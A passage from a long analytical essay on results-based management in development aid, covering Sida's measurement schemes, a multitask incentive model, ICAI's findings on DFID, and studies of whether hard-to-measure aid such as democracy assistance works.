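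In the years before the first scheme, some of the loudest demands for scrutiny came from the left. Radical critics accused the government of using aid to promote Swedish business and of describing its aims vaguely so that nobody could check. According to *From Unconditional Solidarity to Conditional Evaluability*, a history of the Swedish debate, they called public scrutiny of aid "a basic democratic value" and expected it to show that aid was failing the poor.

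Sida's first scheme was results valuation, which Dahlgren (1971) set out in a programme proposal, *Resultatvärdering*. Before Sida approved a project, an official had to write down its goals, planned production, activities and costs, with indicators for each level of goal, and then calculate some ratios. If the plan was to drill 200 wells for a million kronor and the drillers finished only 150 for the same money, productivity was 75% of the planned level. The official also had to express the project's progress towards its main goal as a number and divide it by the total cost, which was much harder because a goal such as better health has no obvious unit.

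Only about 10% of the staff carried out the valuations as intended. Most of the others said that this was impossible, and that asking for the data harmed their relations with recipients. Sida's board eventually called it "unrealistic to expect a quantitative assessment of effectiveness", though Sweden's National Audit Office kept insisting that it could be done. Sida replaced the method, and in 1981 introduced another scheme, Project–Programme Follow-Up, which published catalogues of results in 1984 and 1987.

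Sida made the logframe compulsory in 1995 and added the Sida Rating System in 1998. At about the same time, the Swedish parliament's auditors, Riksdagens revisorer, were reviewing how the government steered and followed up aid, though their review may not have prompted the rating system. Sida's staff guidelines, *SiRS* (2004), instructed programme officers to rate every project that received more than three million kronor over more than two years. At least once a year, the officer scored how well the project was keeping to its plan and how likely it was to miss its objective, then showed the draft to a supervisor.

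The guidelines warned that a project could hit most of its targets while its relevance was in doubt, and that another could stray from its plan and still be approaching its objective. But few staff did the ratings. Alexius and Vähämäki cite a 2000 assessment that found only four of nearly 5,000 projects had met the requirement to rate progress against the original plan. If small projects were already exempt, the true compliance rate was higher. After an internal campaign, compliance reached 25% in 2004.

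The 2012 scheme, the Results Summary, was compulsory. In 2009 a whistleblower in Zambia's health ministry had revealed that almost 50 million kronor of public money was missing, about a tenth of it Swedish. Swedish aid had helped set up the whistleblower system, so one of its own controls had worked. But Sweden's aid minister, Gunilla Carlsson, wrote that the same thing could be happening in every aid project, and the government cut Sida's budget severely. The Local, a news site, quotes Carlsson's promise to "increase our demands both on Sida and ourselves" and describes a report that urged Sida to adopt a uniform system for managing by results. An article from FUF (2011), a Swedish development association, suggests that there was also a party motive, because many people in aid distrusted a minister from the centre-right Moderate Party and a clear reform was a chance to win credibility.

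Sida responded with its most demanding matrix so far. An organisational crisis in 2011 had affected everyone at the agency, and Vähämäki thinks fear explains why they adopted the scheme so fully. She noticed that staff had put their objections to earlier schemes on file but no longer did so. But by the end of 2016, the government was promoting "trust-based management". In February 2017 Sida held a seminar called Reclaim the Results, where it told nearly 250 organisations that it no longer required a particular matrix.

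### What the initiatives achieved

Vähämäki found much the same sequence each time. Criticism of aid grew, Sida announced a scheme, and the criticism died down before anyone had reported a result. The designers knew from experience that the form might fail, but they added every requirement they could think of, probably to protect themselves from further questions. Staff objected to the form but seldom to the idea of results. Managers then changed the categories, the purpose or the intended readers until they ran out of options. They judged the data too poor to publish, and the scheme faded away after it began to harm Sida's reputation.

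Apart from the two catalogues, Sida never officially published results from any of the four initiatives, and it did not use the results in agency-wide decisions. Vähämäki nevertheless thinks the schemes met a need by convincing outsiders that the agency was trying. The government went on funding aid, and public support for it has grown since the 1970s. Some staff told her that completing the forms gave them "a sense of safety". She cannot show that aid would have lost support without the schemes, but if reassurance was their main benefit, Sida might have achieved it while spending less. She tried to add up their cost but found it too difficult, and she found no sign that the planners of any scheme had discussed whether the expense was worthwhile.

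She predicted that the next peak would come between 2022 and 2026, but the cycle is less regular than this implies. She writes that Sida launched a scheme every 10 to 12 years, though the gaps were 10, 17 and 14 years. EBA (2023), a government committee that evaluates Swedish aid, wrote that for some years Sida's most common planning model had been the theory of change, a general account of how the agency's work is supposed to achieve the government's goals. Individual projects normally have one too. A theory of change keeps the logframe's causal reasoning but does not need its numbers.

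### Pragmatic bureaucracy

Alexius and Vähämäki wanted to know why performance requirements hinder some aid projects and help others. They did about 80 interviews with people who administer aid in public agencies, companies, NGOs and universities, and analysed hundreds of documents. All the projects received at least some Swedish public money. Their cases include a federation of trade unions, a chemicals programme in South-East Asia and the International Science Programme, which supports research in poorer countries.

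They found less obsessive measurement disorder than they had expected. Most officials practised what the book calls pragmatic bureaucracy, in which "bureaucracy is used rationally when possible, and pragmatically when needed". These officials followed rules but used their judgement about how far to take them, trying to avoid obsessive measurement without allowing corruption or favouritism. Corruption is a real danger, and SNS, a Swedish research organisation, describes an experiment with about 120 Sida-funded non-profits in which stricter control reduced irregularities.

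The finding does not refute Natsios, partly because the two researchers define his term differently. He meant a belief about counting, whereas they mean a condition in which an organisation becomes so preoccupied with measurement and control that it risks losing touch with its mission. An agency's leaders could hold the belief while its staff prevent the condition. The evidence also comes largely from officials' accounts of their own work, and they have reason to present themselves as sensible. This evidence cannot show whether aid recipients did better when officials were pragmatic.

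One of the Sida managers interviewed was considering support for research in Cambodia. She could approve only five years of funding at a time, but she expected to wait 20 years for the real result, a university system able to train its own researchers. Another manager looked for early signs of success, such as a scientist who had once received a Sida grant and now sat on an influential committee. The manager could not prove that the grant had made the difference, but thought it fair to assume that it had helped. Sida's head of research cooperation was not happy with her staff's annual reports. Her staff were so tired after entering all the numbers that their analysis suffered, and she had to search the text to find out what had happened in a project. She told them she disliked the numbers they had chosen.

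According to the book, officials are more likely to ask for excessive measurement when they need results long before a project can produce them. Their knowledge of the country or the subject also matters. Without it, a funder may find a complicated result confusing even if it is accurate and good. Officials then tend to look for signs of a well-run organisation, such as recognised procedures and management tools, and treat them as evidence that good results will follow. Six reviews of the International Science Programme between 1977 and 2018 found that it helped to achieve results. But evaluators also criticised how it measured them, including the new methods it tried.

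Trust can reduce the risk, but officials cannot rely on it openly. In all the case studies, recipients said that good personal relations with the funder had helped their projects succeed. Funders seldom mentioned these relations, because after a scandal a friendship can look like favouritism. Formal controls can sometimes take the place of personal relations. Organisation & Society's *The trust paradox* (2021) argues that control and management can build trust. This is plausible when the two sides are strangers, because an audit that both accept lets them work together before they know each other well.

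### Four ways to handle a requirement

Staff can negotiate the indicator with the funder. The NGO in the invented nurses' project might ask its funder to count nurses still working in the district a year after the course, instead of nurses who complete it. The number would be smaller and come later, but it would be more useful. Shutt found some good examples of indicators that programmes could change as their work changed. Whether funders agreed to these indicators, and whether they worked, often depended on the individuals involved.

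Staff can also translate, which means describing the same work in terms that make sense to each side. Sida counted a meeting with businesses as a result because cooperation with companies was a political priority. This puzzled a manager from Volvo, who thought that "we hadn't achieved anything yet". A good translator could report the meeting to Sida as progress and still press the companies to act, without misleading anyone. Translators also choose examples that people far from the work can grasp. Officials like to mention a cholera vaccine, for instance, because anyone can picture the vials. Sida and many other funders had supported the research behind it since the 1980s, so the vaccine's success is weak evidence of what any one grant achieved.

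A riskier tactic is to keep the formal report separate from the real plan, which organisation researchers call decoupling. Eyben did this on a small scale when she invented a number for her logframe. Alexius and Vähämäki think that decoupling, combined with translation, can protect effective local work from the funder's demands. But it can protect ineffective work just as well, and the funder has no way to tell which kind it is funding.

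Finally, a manager who has to commission an evaluation anyway can use it to win an argument with colleagues. Evaluations can change minds inside an organisation, as Johnson's did in Croydon. The tactic seems to work less well on funders. The former secretary-general of Union to Union, the trade union federation, thought its evaluations "speak very much for our cause". But she said that Sida treated the good results as unimportant and asked whether the federation's way of organising was cost-effective.

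### Who does the extra work

Union to Union receives money from Sida and passes it on to other organisations. After the Reclaim the Results seminar, it left the results matrix out of its next application, as Sida's new guidelines allowed. The Sida officer handling the application phoned to say that she could not evaluate it without one. "We can't write blank cheques," she told the researchers. Union to Union had about three weeks to produce a matrix. It managed without much trouble because it had never passed Sida's new freedom on to its own applicants and still required logframes from all of them.

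Alexius and Vähämäki explain this by pointing out that most aid organisations are both recipients and donors. Union to Union's programme manager was happy to skip the form as a recipient but thought it responsible to require one as a donor. They also cite a study by Laurén, who followed reporting requirements from Sida through Forum Syd, a Swedish NGO, to an organisation in Asia. Reports became more frequent and more detailed along the way, while measures to simplify them gradually disappeared.

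The last organisation in the chain therefore faces the heaviest demands, often with the fewest staff, and cannot pass the work on. A large NGO can employ somebody who knows how donors think and write, but a local group of five may have to take its director away from her work, pay a consultant or give up on the grant. The book has little about groups that give up, because it covers projects that received Swedish money. Its picture of officials who cope well may be accurate for those projects but too favourable for the aid system as a whole.

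Skilful coping may also keep bad requirements in place. When most of Sida's staff failed to carry out results valuation in the 1970s, the board had to admit that the method was unrealistic. But a minister who receives a full set of matrices has no reason to suspect that they are useless. Open resistance did not end the cycle either, since another scheme was introduced in 1981, and Vähämäki found that once a scheme had ended, few people wanted to know why. Managers could at least learn something from resistance, as they can from an openly renegotiated indicator, whereas they learn nothing from decoupling. The case for coping is therefore strongest when staff can bargain with a funder who is willing to listen.

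Vähämäki relies on agencies as well as the skill of their staff. In her seminar presentation *The politics of the results agenda in Sweden* (2018), she advised agencies to find out what each user of results needs to know, say what information can be produced, and measure the effectiveness and cost of their results schemes. Had Sida done this, it could have dropped a useless form before its staff rebelled.

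### What Shutt found missing from the alternatives

Other reformers wanted to replace standard results management instead of coping with it. Shutt reviewed their proposals in 2016, using academic articles, think-tank papers, blogs and interviews, mostly about British experience. In one approach, people start with a local problem, try a small solution and adjust it as they learn. For example, a district health office might find that children with pneumonia get the wrong treatment because clinics run out of antibiotics. It might then spend its money on delivering more antibiotics instead of on a course for nurses. Other proposals called for closer analysis of local politics and power, or for judging programmes by long-term outcomes instead of short-term outputs.

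Shutt found many such ideas, and some signs that they could lead to better results. But attempts to introduce political analysis and theories of change into agencies run on targets had been disappointing, and much of the work seemed to ignore gender. The new approaches were also hard to use in large programmes with many layers of funders and contractors. They need frequent contact and mutual trust, while donors under political pressure have to look transparent and in control of risk. Payment by results had seemed to offer a solution, but early findings suggested that it often focused on the wrong results.

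Shutt thought that showing whether flexible, politically informed programmes worked should be a priority. Some people feared that the methods of gathering this evidence would bring back the assumptions the reformers were trying to escape. That is a reason to choose the methods carefully, but without evidence donors would have to take these programmes on trust. Shutt also called for more research on how agencies' personnel policies affect autonomy, trust and social change. If flexible programmes depend on particular officials, agencies need to know how to recruit and keep them, and how a project can survive when those officials move on.

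## Whether reporting demands change what aid workers do

Natsios and the Big Push Forward believe that when funders demand countable results, aid workers neglect whatever nobody counts. DFID staff told Barder that they had feared this but that it had mostly not happened. An economic model from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps clarify the disagreement. It describes an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The paper's first example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores.

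Earlier theory generally assumed that an employee had only one task. A bonus then produced more work, and its main drawback was that the employee could lose money through bad luck. With two tasks, a bonus for one also affects how the employee divides their time. A teacher, for example, may spend more of the lesson on spelling drills and less on getting children to think for themselves.

Suppose the school can measure basic skills (task 1) but not higher-order thinking (task 2). If it wants some effort on both, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is:

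α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring extra work on one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The teacher's dislike of financial risk is r, and σ₁² is the amount of chance in the test scores.

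The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort a teacher takes away from discussion for each extra unit put into drills. If the ratio is one half, a bonus is worth paying only if an hour of drills is worth more than half as much as an hour of discussion. If drills are worth less than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, in effect a fine for good scores. The teacher could avoid the fine by letting scores slip, so the school does best to pay a fixed salary. Even when a bonus is worth paying, it should be smaller if scores depend heavily on chance or the teacher is anxious about money.

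This advice assumes that people do some good work for a plain salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that employees may enjoy their work up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it, which seems true of most people who take jobs in aid. They also allow for tasks that make each other easier (C₁₂ is negative), in which case rewarding the measured task also helps the other one.

Aid agencies seldom tie their officers' pay to results, but promotions, new grants and avoiding a bad audit can all serve as rewards. A report that nobody acts on brings no reward, so in the model its only effect would be to leave less time for other work.

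### One officer, sixty days

Suppose an aid officer has 60 working days left after the year's paperwork. A day of vaccination work produces 1 unit of value, and a day spent helping the health ministry run its own clinics produces 2. The officer spends 30 days on each, for a total value of 90. The agency then starts scoring officers on vaccination alone. The officer moves to 50 days of vaccination and 10 at the ministry, so the score rises from 30 to 50 but the total value falls from 90 to 70.

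With other assumptions, the same score can do good.

| Assumption | Total value before the score | Total value after it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 70 |
| A vaccination day is worth 3 | 150 | 170 |
| Only the first ten days at the ministry do any good | 50 | 70 |
| The officer used to waste 20 days, and spent 25 on vaccination and 15 at the ministry | 55 | 70 |

The first row is roughly Natsios's view of USAID. It assumes that the officer was already working all 60 days, and that the thirtieth day at the ministry achieves as much as the first. The third row might fit a minister who has time for only ten meetings a year. In the fourth, a lazy or badly managed officer does more because of the score, which is what many taxpayers hope for when they ask for results.

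Paperwork does harm in a different way, by taking up the officer's time. If new forms took ten more days and the officer divided the remaining 50 evenly, the total would fall from 90 to 75, even if the officer ignored the score. Natsios complains about both effects, but they need different remedies. Shorter forms would give back the ten days but wouldn't stop an officer from neglecting the ministry to improve a score.

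Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, with strong rewards only for the first. An aid agency could give one officer vaccination targets and leave a colleague free to work with the ministry. Natsios's proposed exemptions for scholarships and think tanks would have a similar effect. But if headquarters gives money to whichever programmes have the best scores, the colleague working with the ministry may soon have no budget. The evidence therefore has to cover what agencies fund as well as how their staff spend their time.

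### What staff reported

Brendan Whitty's survey for the Big Push Forward is the network's broadest evidence. According to Eyben, about 150 development agency staff answered it online. Monitoring and evaluation staff reported better experiences of results-based management than programme officers did, and senior staff were more positive than technical advisers or middle managers.

The pattern fits the model, because programme officers must balance reporting against other duties, whereas reporting is a large part of a monitoring specialist's job. It also fits the simpler explanation that people like policies that make their own work more important. The respondents chose to take part, so the survey cannot show how common either view was. Very few came from recipient governments or national NGOs, and fewer still from small organisations in poorer countries, which tend to face the heaviest reporting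 demands.

Eyben and Guijt report complaints that pressure to account for results produced "sausage numbers" and left little time to adapt programmes to complex change. But Eyben describes a "squeezed middle" of programme officers who tried to protect local partners from the requirements. Some kept working as they thought best and reported whatever was required. If many officers did this, the agenda changed their reports more than their work, and critics who rely on the paperwork will overestimate its effect.

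Some of the pressure to report came from aid workers themselves. Swiss aid staff who met in Berne in 2013 thought that colleagues could be too zealous and report numbers that were neither necessary nor informative. At Sida, staff told Vähämäki that reporting had made them lose sight of the agency's purpose, and that results, transparency and accountability now came before gender and poverty reduction. The UN human rights office, however, used results-based management to improve its planning and evaluation without, in Eyben's view, giving up its commitment to changing power relations.

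Whitty and Craig Valters later interviewed more than 60 people, including former secretaries of state, for a larger study of DFID, *The politics of the results agenda in DFID 1997-2017*. In a 2018 presentation of the study, they listed among the problems of British aid management a short-term, narrow focus and the placing of accountability to taxpayers above accountability to poor people abroad. Their interviews included people who had made the policy, whom the earlier survey may well have missed. But Whitty worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent.

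DFID questioned its own staff on a larger scale in July 2013, when 446 of them took part in a survey (DFID 2013). The survey was about their use of evidence, so it did not answer Eyben and Roche's question about how the department's rules changed people's behaviour.

### What ICAI saw at DFID

Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), had better access than the Big Push Forward. Its 2015 report, *DFID's approach to delivering impact*, draws on ICAI's 44 earlier reports and the 67 field visits behind them. ICAI also studied the British programmes in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Pakistan, spoke to more than 400 people the aid was meant to help, and examined the results paperwork of 18 programmes, 16 of them chosen at random.

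Most of the 22 indicators in DFID's published results framework counted outputs, and some counted very minor ones. DFID aimed to "reach" 20 million young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women with nutrition programmes, but it counted anyone who received a single deworming tablet as reached, whether or not their nutrition improved.

In Punjab, Pakistan, DFID wanted the provincial government to spend more on schools. When the province did so, DFID's share of the education budget shrank, and so did the number of pupils DFID could claim. Success with the government therefore lowered DFID's reported results, whereas the invented officer's work at the ministry simply earned no points.

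Some contractors told ICAI that, to hit output targets, they had concentrated on people who were easy to reach instead of the poorest. In programmes meant to strengthen citizens' influence over government, contractors felt pressure to make large grants before the necessary systems were in place. When ICAI asked another contractor what DFID meant by "impact", the contractor replied, "It doesn't come up very often."

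Contractors could also influence what DFID measured. They often helped choose the logframe's indicators at the start of a project, and had good reason to pick things they could control. ICAI saw logframes turning into lists of activities followed by a grand aim that the project could hardly affect. One small climate programme in Rwanda included "wealth creation and poverty reduction" in its intended impact. ICAI considered the aims in ten of the 18 logframes too high.

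In other cases the pressure affected the figures more than the work. TradeMark Southern Africa, a programme to promote regional trade, claimed to have met 83% of its targets. ICAI found that it had fully met 21% and partly met 39%, with the other 40% severely off track. Country offices were similarly tempted to overstate in 2011, when they competed for money by forecasting results. The Pakistan and Nepal offices later had to lower their targets by 18% and 23%.

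Other parts of the report support the defenders of measurement. After DFID adopted a target for women's and girls' access to security and justice, staff no longer had to argue for attention to gender, and the programmes changed in a way the critics would presumably welcome. During floods in Pakistan in 2010, DFID began to track what its partners paid for supplies and what they delivered. In the next year's flood response it used the three most efficient partners instead of 42. An enterprise programme in Ethiopia cancelled an early scheme because the first results suggested it would not work.

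DFID also did a great deal of slow institutional work while the results agenda was at its height. It helped Punjab recruit teachers on merit, remove non-existent teachers from the payroll and set up an independent examination board. ICAI expected that pupils might not benefit measurably for several years. A system that rewards only quick, countable outputs should have discouraged this programme, yet it was one of DFID's largest in education. Perhaps the programme was easier to defend politically because it could report large numbers of pupils.

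ICAI suspected that DFID's staff increasingly achieved lasting good "in spite of the tools and processes established to manage results". It blamed the way DFID communicated its priorities to staff and partners, and did not think the problem was inherent in the results agenda. Under the model, this diagnosis looks a little optimistic, because a contractor paid partly for outputs will focus on outputs whatever the department says about impact. In the year to September 2013, 71% of the contracts that DFID issued centrally tied some payment to performance, mostly to outputs.

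ICAI did not compare similar programmes with and without these requirements, and much of its evidence consists of partners' accounts of the pressure they felt. Some of that pressure had other sources, which could also affect an agency with no indicators. DFID's budget was growing fast, so contractors had to meet ambitious spending targets. In fragile states, DFID staff often stayed in a post for only 18 months to two years, and their successors liked to redesign projects.

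DFID (2015) accepted two of ICAI's seven recommendations and parts of the other five. ICAI had asked for a results framework that captured institution building and policy influence as well as quantities. DFID answered that its operational plans and logframes already measured the full range of results, and that logframes could include qualitative indicators. The formats allowed for this, but an internal review in 2013 had found that only a third of spending departments still used the full results frameworks designed to accompany the operational plans.

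### Projects, classrooms and clinics

Better evidence would compare work done under different degrees of control. In 2015 Eyben considered a draft study of Nigeria's civil service to be almost the only systematic research on the subject. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger published it in 2018 as *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*. They used independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects and surveyed managers in the organisations responsible. A one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with an 18% higher project completion rate, while the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14% lower rate.

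Rasul and Rogger found signs that the incentives did harm because officials had several tasks and the rewards were badly aimed, much as the multitask model predicts. The study measured whether projects were finished, so its findings do not depend on whether officials liked the system. But nobody assigned the management practices at random, and an organisation may tighten monitoring because its projects are already failing. The officials also worked for their own government, Nigeria's, which put them in a different position from an NGO that reports to a foreign donor.

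*Incentives Work* (2012), by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan, reports the opposite result from a randomised trial in India. The NGO Seva Mandir ran one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, where teachers were often absent. In about half of 113 schools, chosen by lottery, a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days worked. Absence fell from 42% to 21%, and after a year the pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher than in the other schools.

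The multitask model can also explain this success. Teachers have to be in the classroom to teach, so rewarding attendance does not draw effort away from the unmeasured part of the job. The researchers found no sign that teachers made up for their extra days by teaching less while they were there. Using the cameras also took very little time. The trial is not evidence for quarterly reports to a donor, because the researchers attributed the improvement mainly to the pay and not to the monitoring alone.

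*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes a related experiment with government nurses in the same district that went less well. Nurses stamped the time on a card, and the health administration was supposed to cut the pay of those who were absent too often. Attendance improved at first. The records stayed accurate, but the administration began to excuse more and more absences, and after 16 months the monitored nurses came to work no more often than the others.

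Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) comes closer to the donors' situation. Honig analysed success ratings for more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies, and compared pairs of USAID and DFID projects in Liberia and South Africa. Agencies that gave field staff more freedom lost less of their effectiveness in unpredictable places. The advantage was smaller or absent where outsiders could easily verify the work, such as road building. The ratings come largely from the agencies themselves, and the agencies differ in many ways besides autonomy. Still, the pattern supports Natsios's distinction between vaccination and ministry work more than it supports a general case against targets. ICAI criticised DFID, but DFID gave its staff more freedom than USAID did.

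### Health's growing share of US aid

Natsios argues that measurement changed what agencies fund. His evidence is that health rose from about 6% of US aid in the 1995 financial year to nearly 30% in 2008. Health programmes produce some of the clearest numbers in aid, and the rise coincided with USAID's new performance system, OMB's ratings and the F indicators.

It also coincided with the worst years of the AIDS epidemic in Africa. Around the turn of the century, the price of treatment fell from more than $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars, which made large-scale treatment possible in poor countries. In 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight the disease. Campaigners, churches and members of both parties supported the plan. Its promise of countable results probably helped it through Congress, but a deadly epidemic and an effective treatment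 would have made a strong case under any reporting system.

Health's share of aid can rise without other work losing money. If health goes from 6% to 30% of a fixed budget of 100, everything else falls from 94 to 70, but if the budget doubles, everything else rises to 140. US aid more than doubled in real terms between 1995 and 2008, so the other sectors together probably received more in 2008 than in 1995. Institution building may still have lost share to schools or roads within that total, but health's share does not show whether it did.

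Other donors also increased health spending in these years, though Natsios thought no European agency had layers of oversight like America's. Many of these donors contributed to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which opened in 2002. The British case suggests that politicians often choose the purpose of aid first. According to ICAI, the Treasury told DFID to spend £500 million a year on malaria and 30% of its budget in fragile states. The malaria target favoured work that is easy to count, but the fragile-states target sent money to places where results are especially hard to achieve, even though the government was asking for more results than any before it.

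The health figures fit Natsios's thesis, but the AIDS epidemic explains them at least as well. His thesis would have more support if countable work such as vaccination and water supply had grown faster than institutional work even with AIDS programs excluded, and if it had grown fastest in the agencies with the strictest reporting requirements.

### What the paperwork costs

It is easier to believe that reporting takes up aid workers' time than that it changes their priorities, because every form takes time to fill in. But there are few good figures. Schofield's account of a year at USAID is one man's estimate, and Vähämäki gave up trying to add up the cost of Sida's schemes. Samantha Power's target of freeing three million staff hours suggests the possible scale. USAID then had roughly 10,000 staff, so the target amounted to about 300 hours each, or more than seven working weeks. However,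 it was a goal rather than a measurement of time lost, and it covered all kinds of red tape.

Partners often told ICAI that the cost of dealing with DFID was among the highest of any donor. They accepted the need to be rigorous about costs and results but doubted that anyone used all the information for management. DFID's plan for Zambia at one point had 71 indicators, each with its own baseline, milestones and targets. ICAI also cites an international peer review which found that the supply of evaluations seemed to exceed DFID's "capacity to effectively absorb and use the information".

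Timesheets and surveys of grantees don't capture the full burden of reporting, because they miss small organisations that are put off by the requirements and never apply.

A donor could measure much of this without great expense. It could take 200 small grants and randomly assign half the grantees to report every quarter and the rest once a year. Staff in both groups would keep time diaries, and independent visitors would judge the work itself, including the parts that no indicator covers. When DFID extended the logframe to small projects in 2011, it could have run a similar test by starting with half of them.

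## Whether the most valuable aid is the hardest to measure

Natsios's case against counting depends on his claim that the aid that changes a country most is the hardest to measure. By change he means lasting change in institutions and policy, whereas the Big Push Forward meant shifts in unequal power. If he is right, an agency that funds what it can measure will gradually give up its best work. But he uses "hard to measure" for several problems that need different remedies.

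| Why a change is hard to measure | An example from Natsios | What a donor could do |
|---|---|---|
| No number could represent it | A debate about property rights | Rely on judgement |
| The results come years later | Scholarships for officials | Wait, then measure |
| Other people and events also played a part | A war that aid may have prevented | Compare many cases, or claim only to have helped |
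| Nobody has paid for a good indicator | Institution building, compared with health | Pay for one |

### Natsios's own examples

USAID paid the Asia Foundation to organise the national assemblies that led to Afghanistan's 2004 constitution. The foundation hired 62 foreign staff and two constitutional scholars, an Australian and a Kenyan, so that nobody could call the result an American invention. Natsios asks how anyone could quantify this work and whether we should judge the American convention of 1787 by the length of its constitution.

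People can observe whether a constitution works by checking whether elections take place on time and whether the government obeys a court that rules against it. Afghanistan's constitution would have scored fairly well in 2005, worse after the disputed presidential election of 2009, and very badly after August 2021, when the Taliban took power and set it aside. The main difficulty is timing. Credit is also hard to assign, because Afghan delegates approved the constitution, and nobody would blame the Asia Foundation's logistics for the Taliban's return.

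Hernando de Soto, a Peruvian economist, argues that poor people could do more with their homes and businesses if they had legal title to them. USAID supplied more than 90% of his research institute's budget from 1982 to 2002. Natsios asks how to quantify a debate over ideas, and his argument is stronger here because influence on what governments think has no natural unit. But researchers can test whether the ideas are right. Natsios admits that field evaluations had not confirmed everything de Soto predicted and had found some benefits he did not expect. Erica Field, for example, found in *Entitled to Work* (2007) that Peruvian squatters who received titles worked more hours away from home, apparently because they no longer had to stay home to guard it. A donor could learn from such research whether titles help poor families without knowing how many governments issued them because of de Soto.

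The benefits of scholarships are hard to measure mainly because they can take decades to appear. A student who leaves for a master's degree at 25 may run a ministry at 50. But Natsios says that USAID's own evaluations confirmed the programme's success, so it was possible to assess it. It is harder to tell how much the scholarships contributed, because the people USAID chose were probably heading for good careers anyway. A donor could estimate this by comparing them, 20 years later, with applicants who had narrowly missed selection.

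Natsios also asks how anyone could prove that aid prevented a conflict. Researchers can't observe the measles cases a vaccine prevents either, but they can estimate the number by comparing thousands of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. They have far fewer wars to compare, and no two wars are much alike.

Of Natsios's examples, a network of Afghan health clinics fits his thesis least, because it built an institution whose results could be counted. When USAID's health staff designed the programme in late 2001, they told him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. He was under pressure to show results quickly and was disappointed, but they were right. By 2008 the death rate of children under five had fallen by 26%. USAID cannot claim the whole improvement, since the World Bank and the European Union also paid for the clinics and other changes after the Taliban's fall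 may have helped. Even so, Natsios considers the programme one of the most successful in Afghanistan.

Natsios is inconsistent about whether institutional change can be measured. He asks Congress for money to develop indicators for neglected kinds of work, and says that health has good indicators because Congress paid for them. If so, past budgets explain part of the link he sees between how transformational a program is and how hard it is to measure, and that link should weaken as other indicators improve.

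### Fourteen years of democracy aid

Natsios's best evidence is a USAID-commissioned statistical study of democracy aid. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007), in *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, used 38,822 USAID budget records to work out how much 165 countries had received for elections, courts, civil society and better government. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at all aid together, including roads and vaccines, and one prominent analysis had found no effect on democracy.

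Their main measure was a 13-point scale based on Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. In simplified form, their model was:

democracy score = country's starting level + its own trend × years + 0.026 × democracy aid + other influences

Aid is measured in millions of dollars a year, averaged over two years. The other influences include economic growth, political violence and how democratic the country's neighbours are. The model gives each country its own starting level and trend, so the estimated effect of aid excludes progress that a country was already making.

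By this estimate, $10 million raised a country's score by about a quarter of a point, much more than the average country's trend of 0.04 points a year. But the average country received only $2.3 million a year, enough to raise its score by 0.06 points. A full point, which corresponds to one step on one of Freedom House's two seven-step ratings, would take about $38 million. Egypt regularly received $30 million to $50 million a year and stayed at about 3 on the 13-point scale.

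Aid might appear to work only because USAID chose countries that were about to improve. To check this, Finkel and colleagues predicted each country's aid partly from how often the *New York Times* mentioned the secretary of state or an assistant secretary in connection with it. They assumed that such mentions attract aid but do not otherwise affect democracy. The estimated effect fell only slightly, to about 0.02 points per million dollars. The assumption may not hold, because a country that gets the secretary of state's attention may also come under diplomatic pressure to reform.

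Natsios concludes from the study that results often appear after a programme has ended, so measuring them earlier may not be very useful. The figures only partly support this. When the researchers separated current aid from the previous period's, current aid had the larger effect (0.021 against 0.015), and still older aid had no detectable effect. They also worked from budget dates and did not know when each programme ended. The delay was clearer for some kinds of work, such as support for independent media, which showed a benefit only in the following period.

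One result was in the wrong direction, with each extra million dollars for human rights work associated with a fall of 0.75 points on a 100-point human rights index. Governments may have cracked down on the groups that received the money, or the groups may have grown bold enough to report more abuses. In the second case, a successful programme would make the indicator worse.

The data were weakest on the outcome Natsios cares about most, a government that can do its job. The researchers had an index of government effectiveness for only four of the 14 years, and the results were ambiguous. The study is therefore better evidence for aid to elections and civil society than for aid to ministries.

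Its spending figures also weaken Natsios's claim that countable work was crowding out the rest during these years. Between 1990 and 2003, USAID's democracy aid rose from $128 million to $817 million after inflation, while the agency's total aid rose by only 19%. He could reply that the sums were still small, since democracy and governance received 8% of the foreign aid budget in 2009, or 4% without Iraq and Afghanistan. But democracy aid was not crowded out, since it grew more than sixfold in those 13 years.

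Later results were much less encouraging. Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building*, examined 145 countries from 2001 to 2014, using a different index that runs from 0 to 100. An extra $10 million added about 0.3 points, compared with about 7 points in 1992–2000. Part of the fall may come from a change in the source of the aid data. The size of the earlier effect is also uncertain, because estimates for largely overlapping periods differ. The quarter-point gain on the old scale is about 2% of its range, while the 7-point gain on the new one is 7%.

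Aid worked better when funding was stable and when the United States gave the country little security assistance. It worked less well where democracy was already in decline. The finding about stable funding fits Natsios's complaint about one-year horizons. But the overall decline in aid's effectiveness shows that an approach can do well in one decade and poorly in the next, so it has to be evaluated more than once.

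Reviews of the wider literature still find that democracy aid helps on average, and Gisselquist (2022) describes its impact as modest but positive. However, Democracy Digest's *When and how democracy aid is effective* reports that in-depth studies of a few countries tend to cast doubt on the findings of large statistical comparisons.

### What the average could not tell USAID

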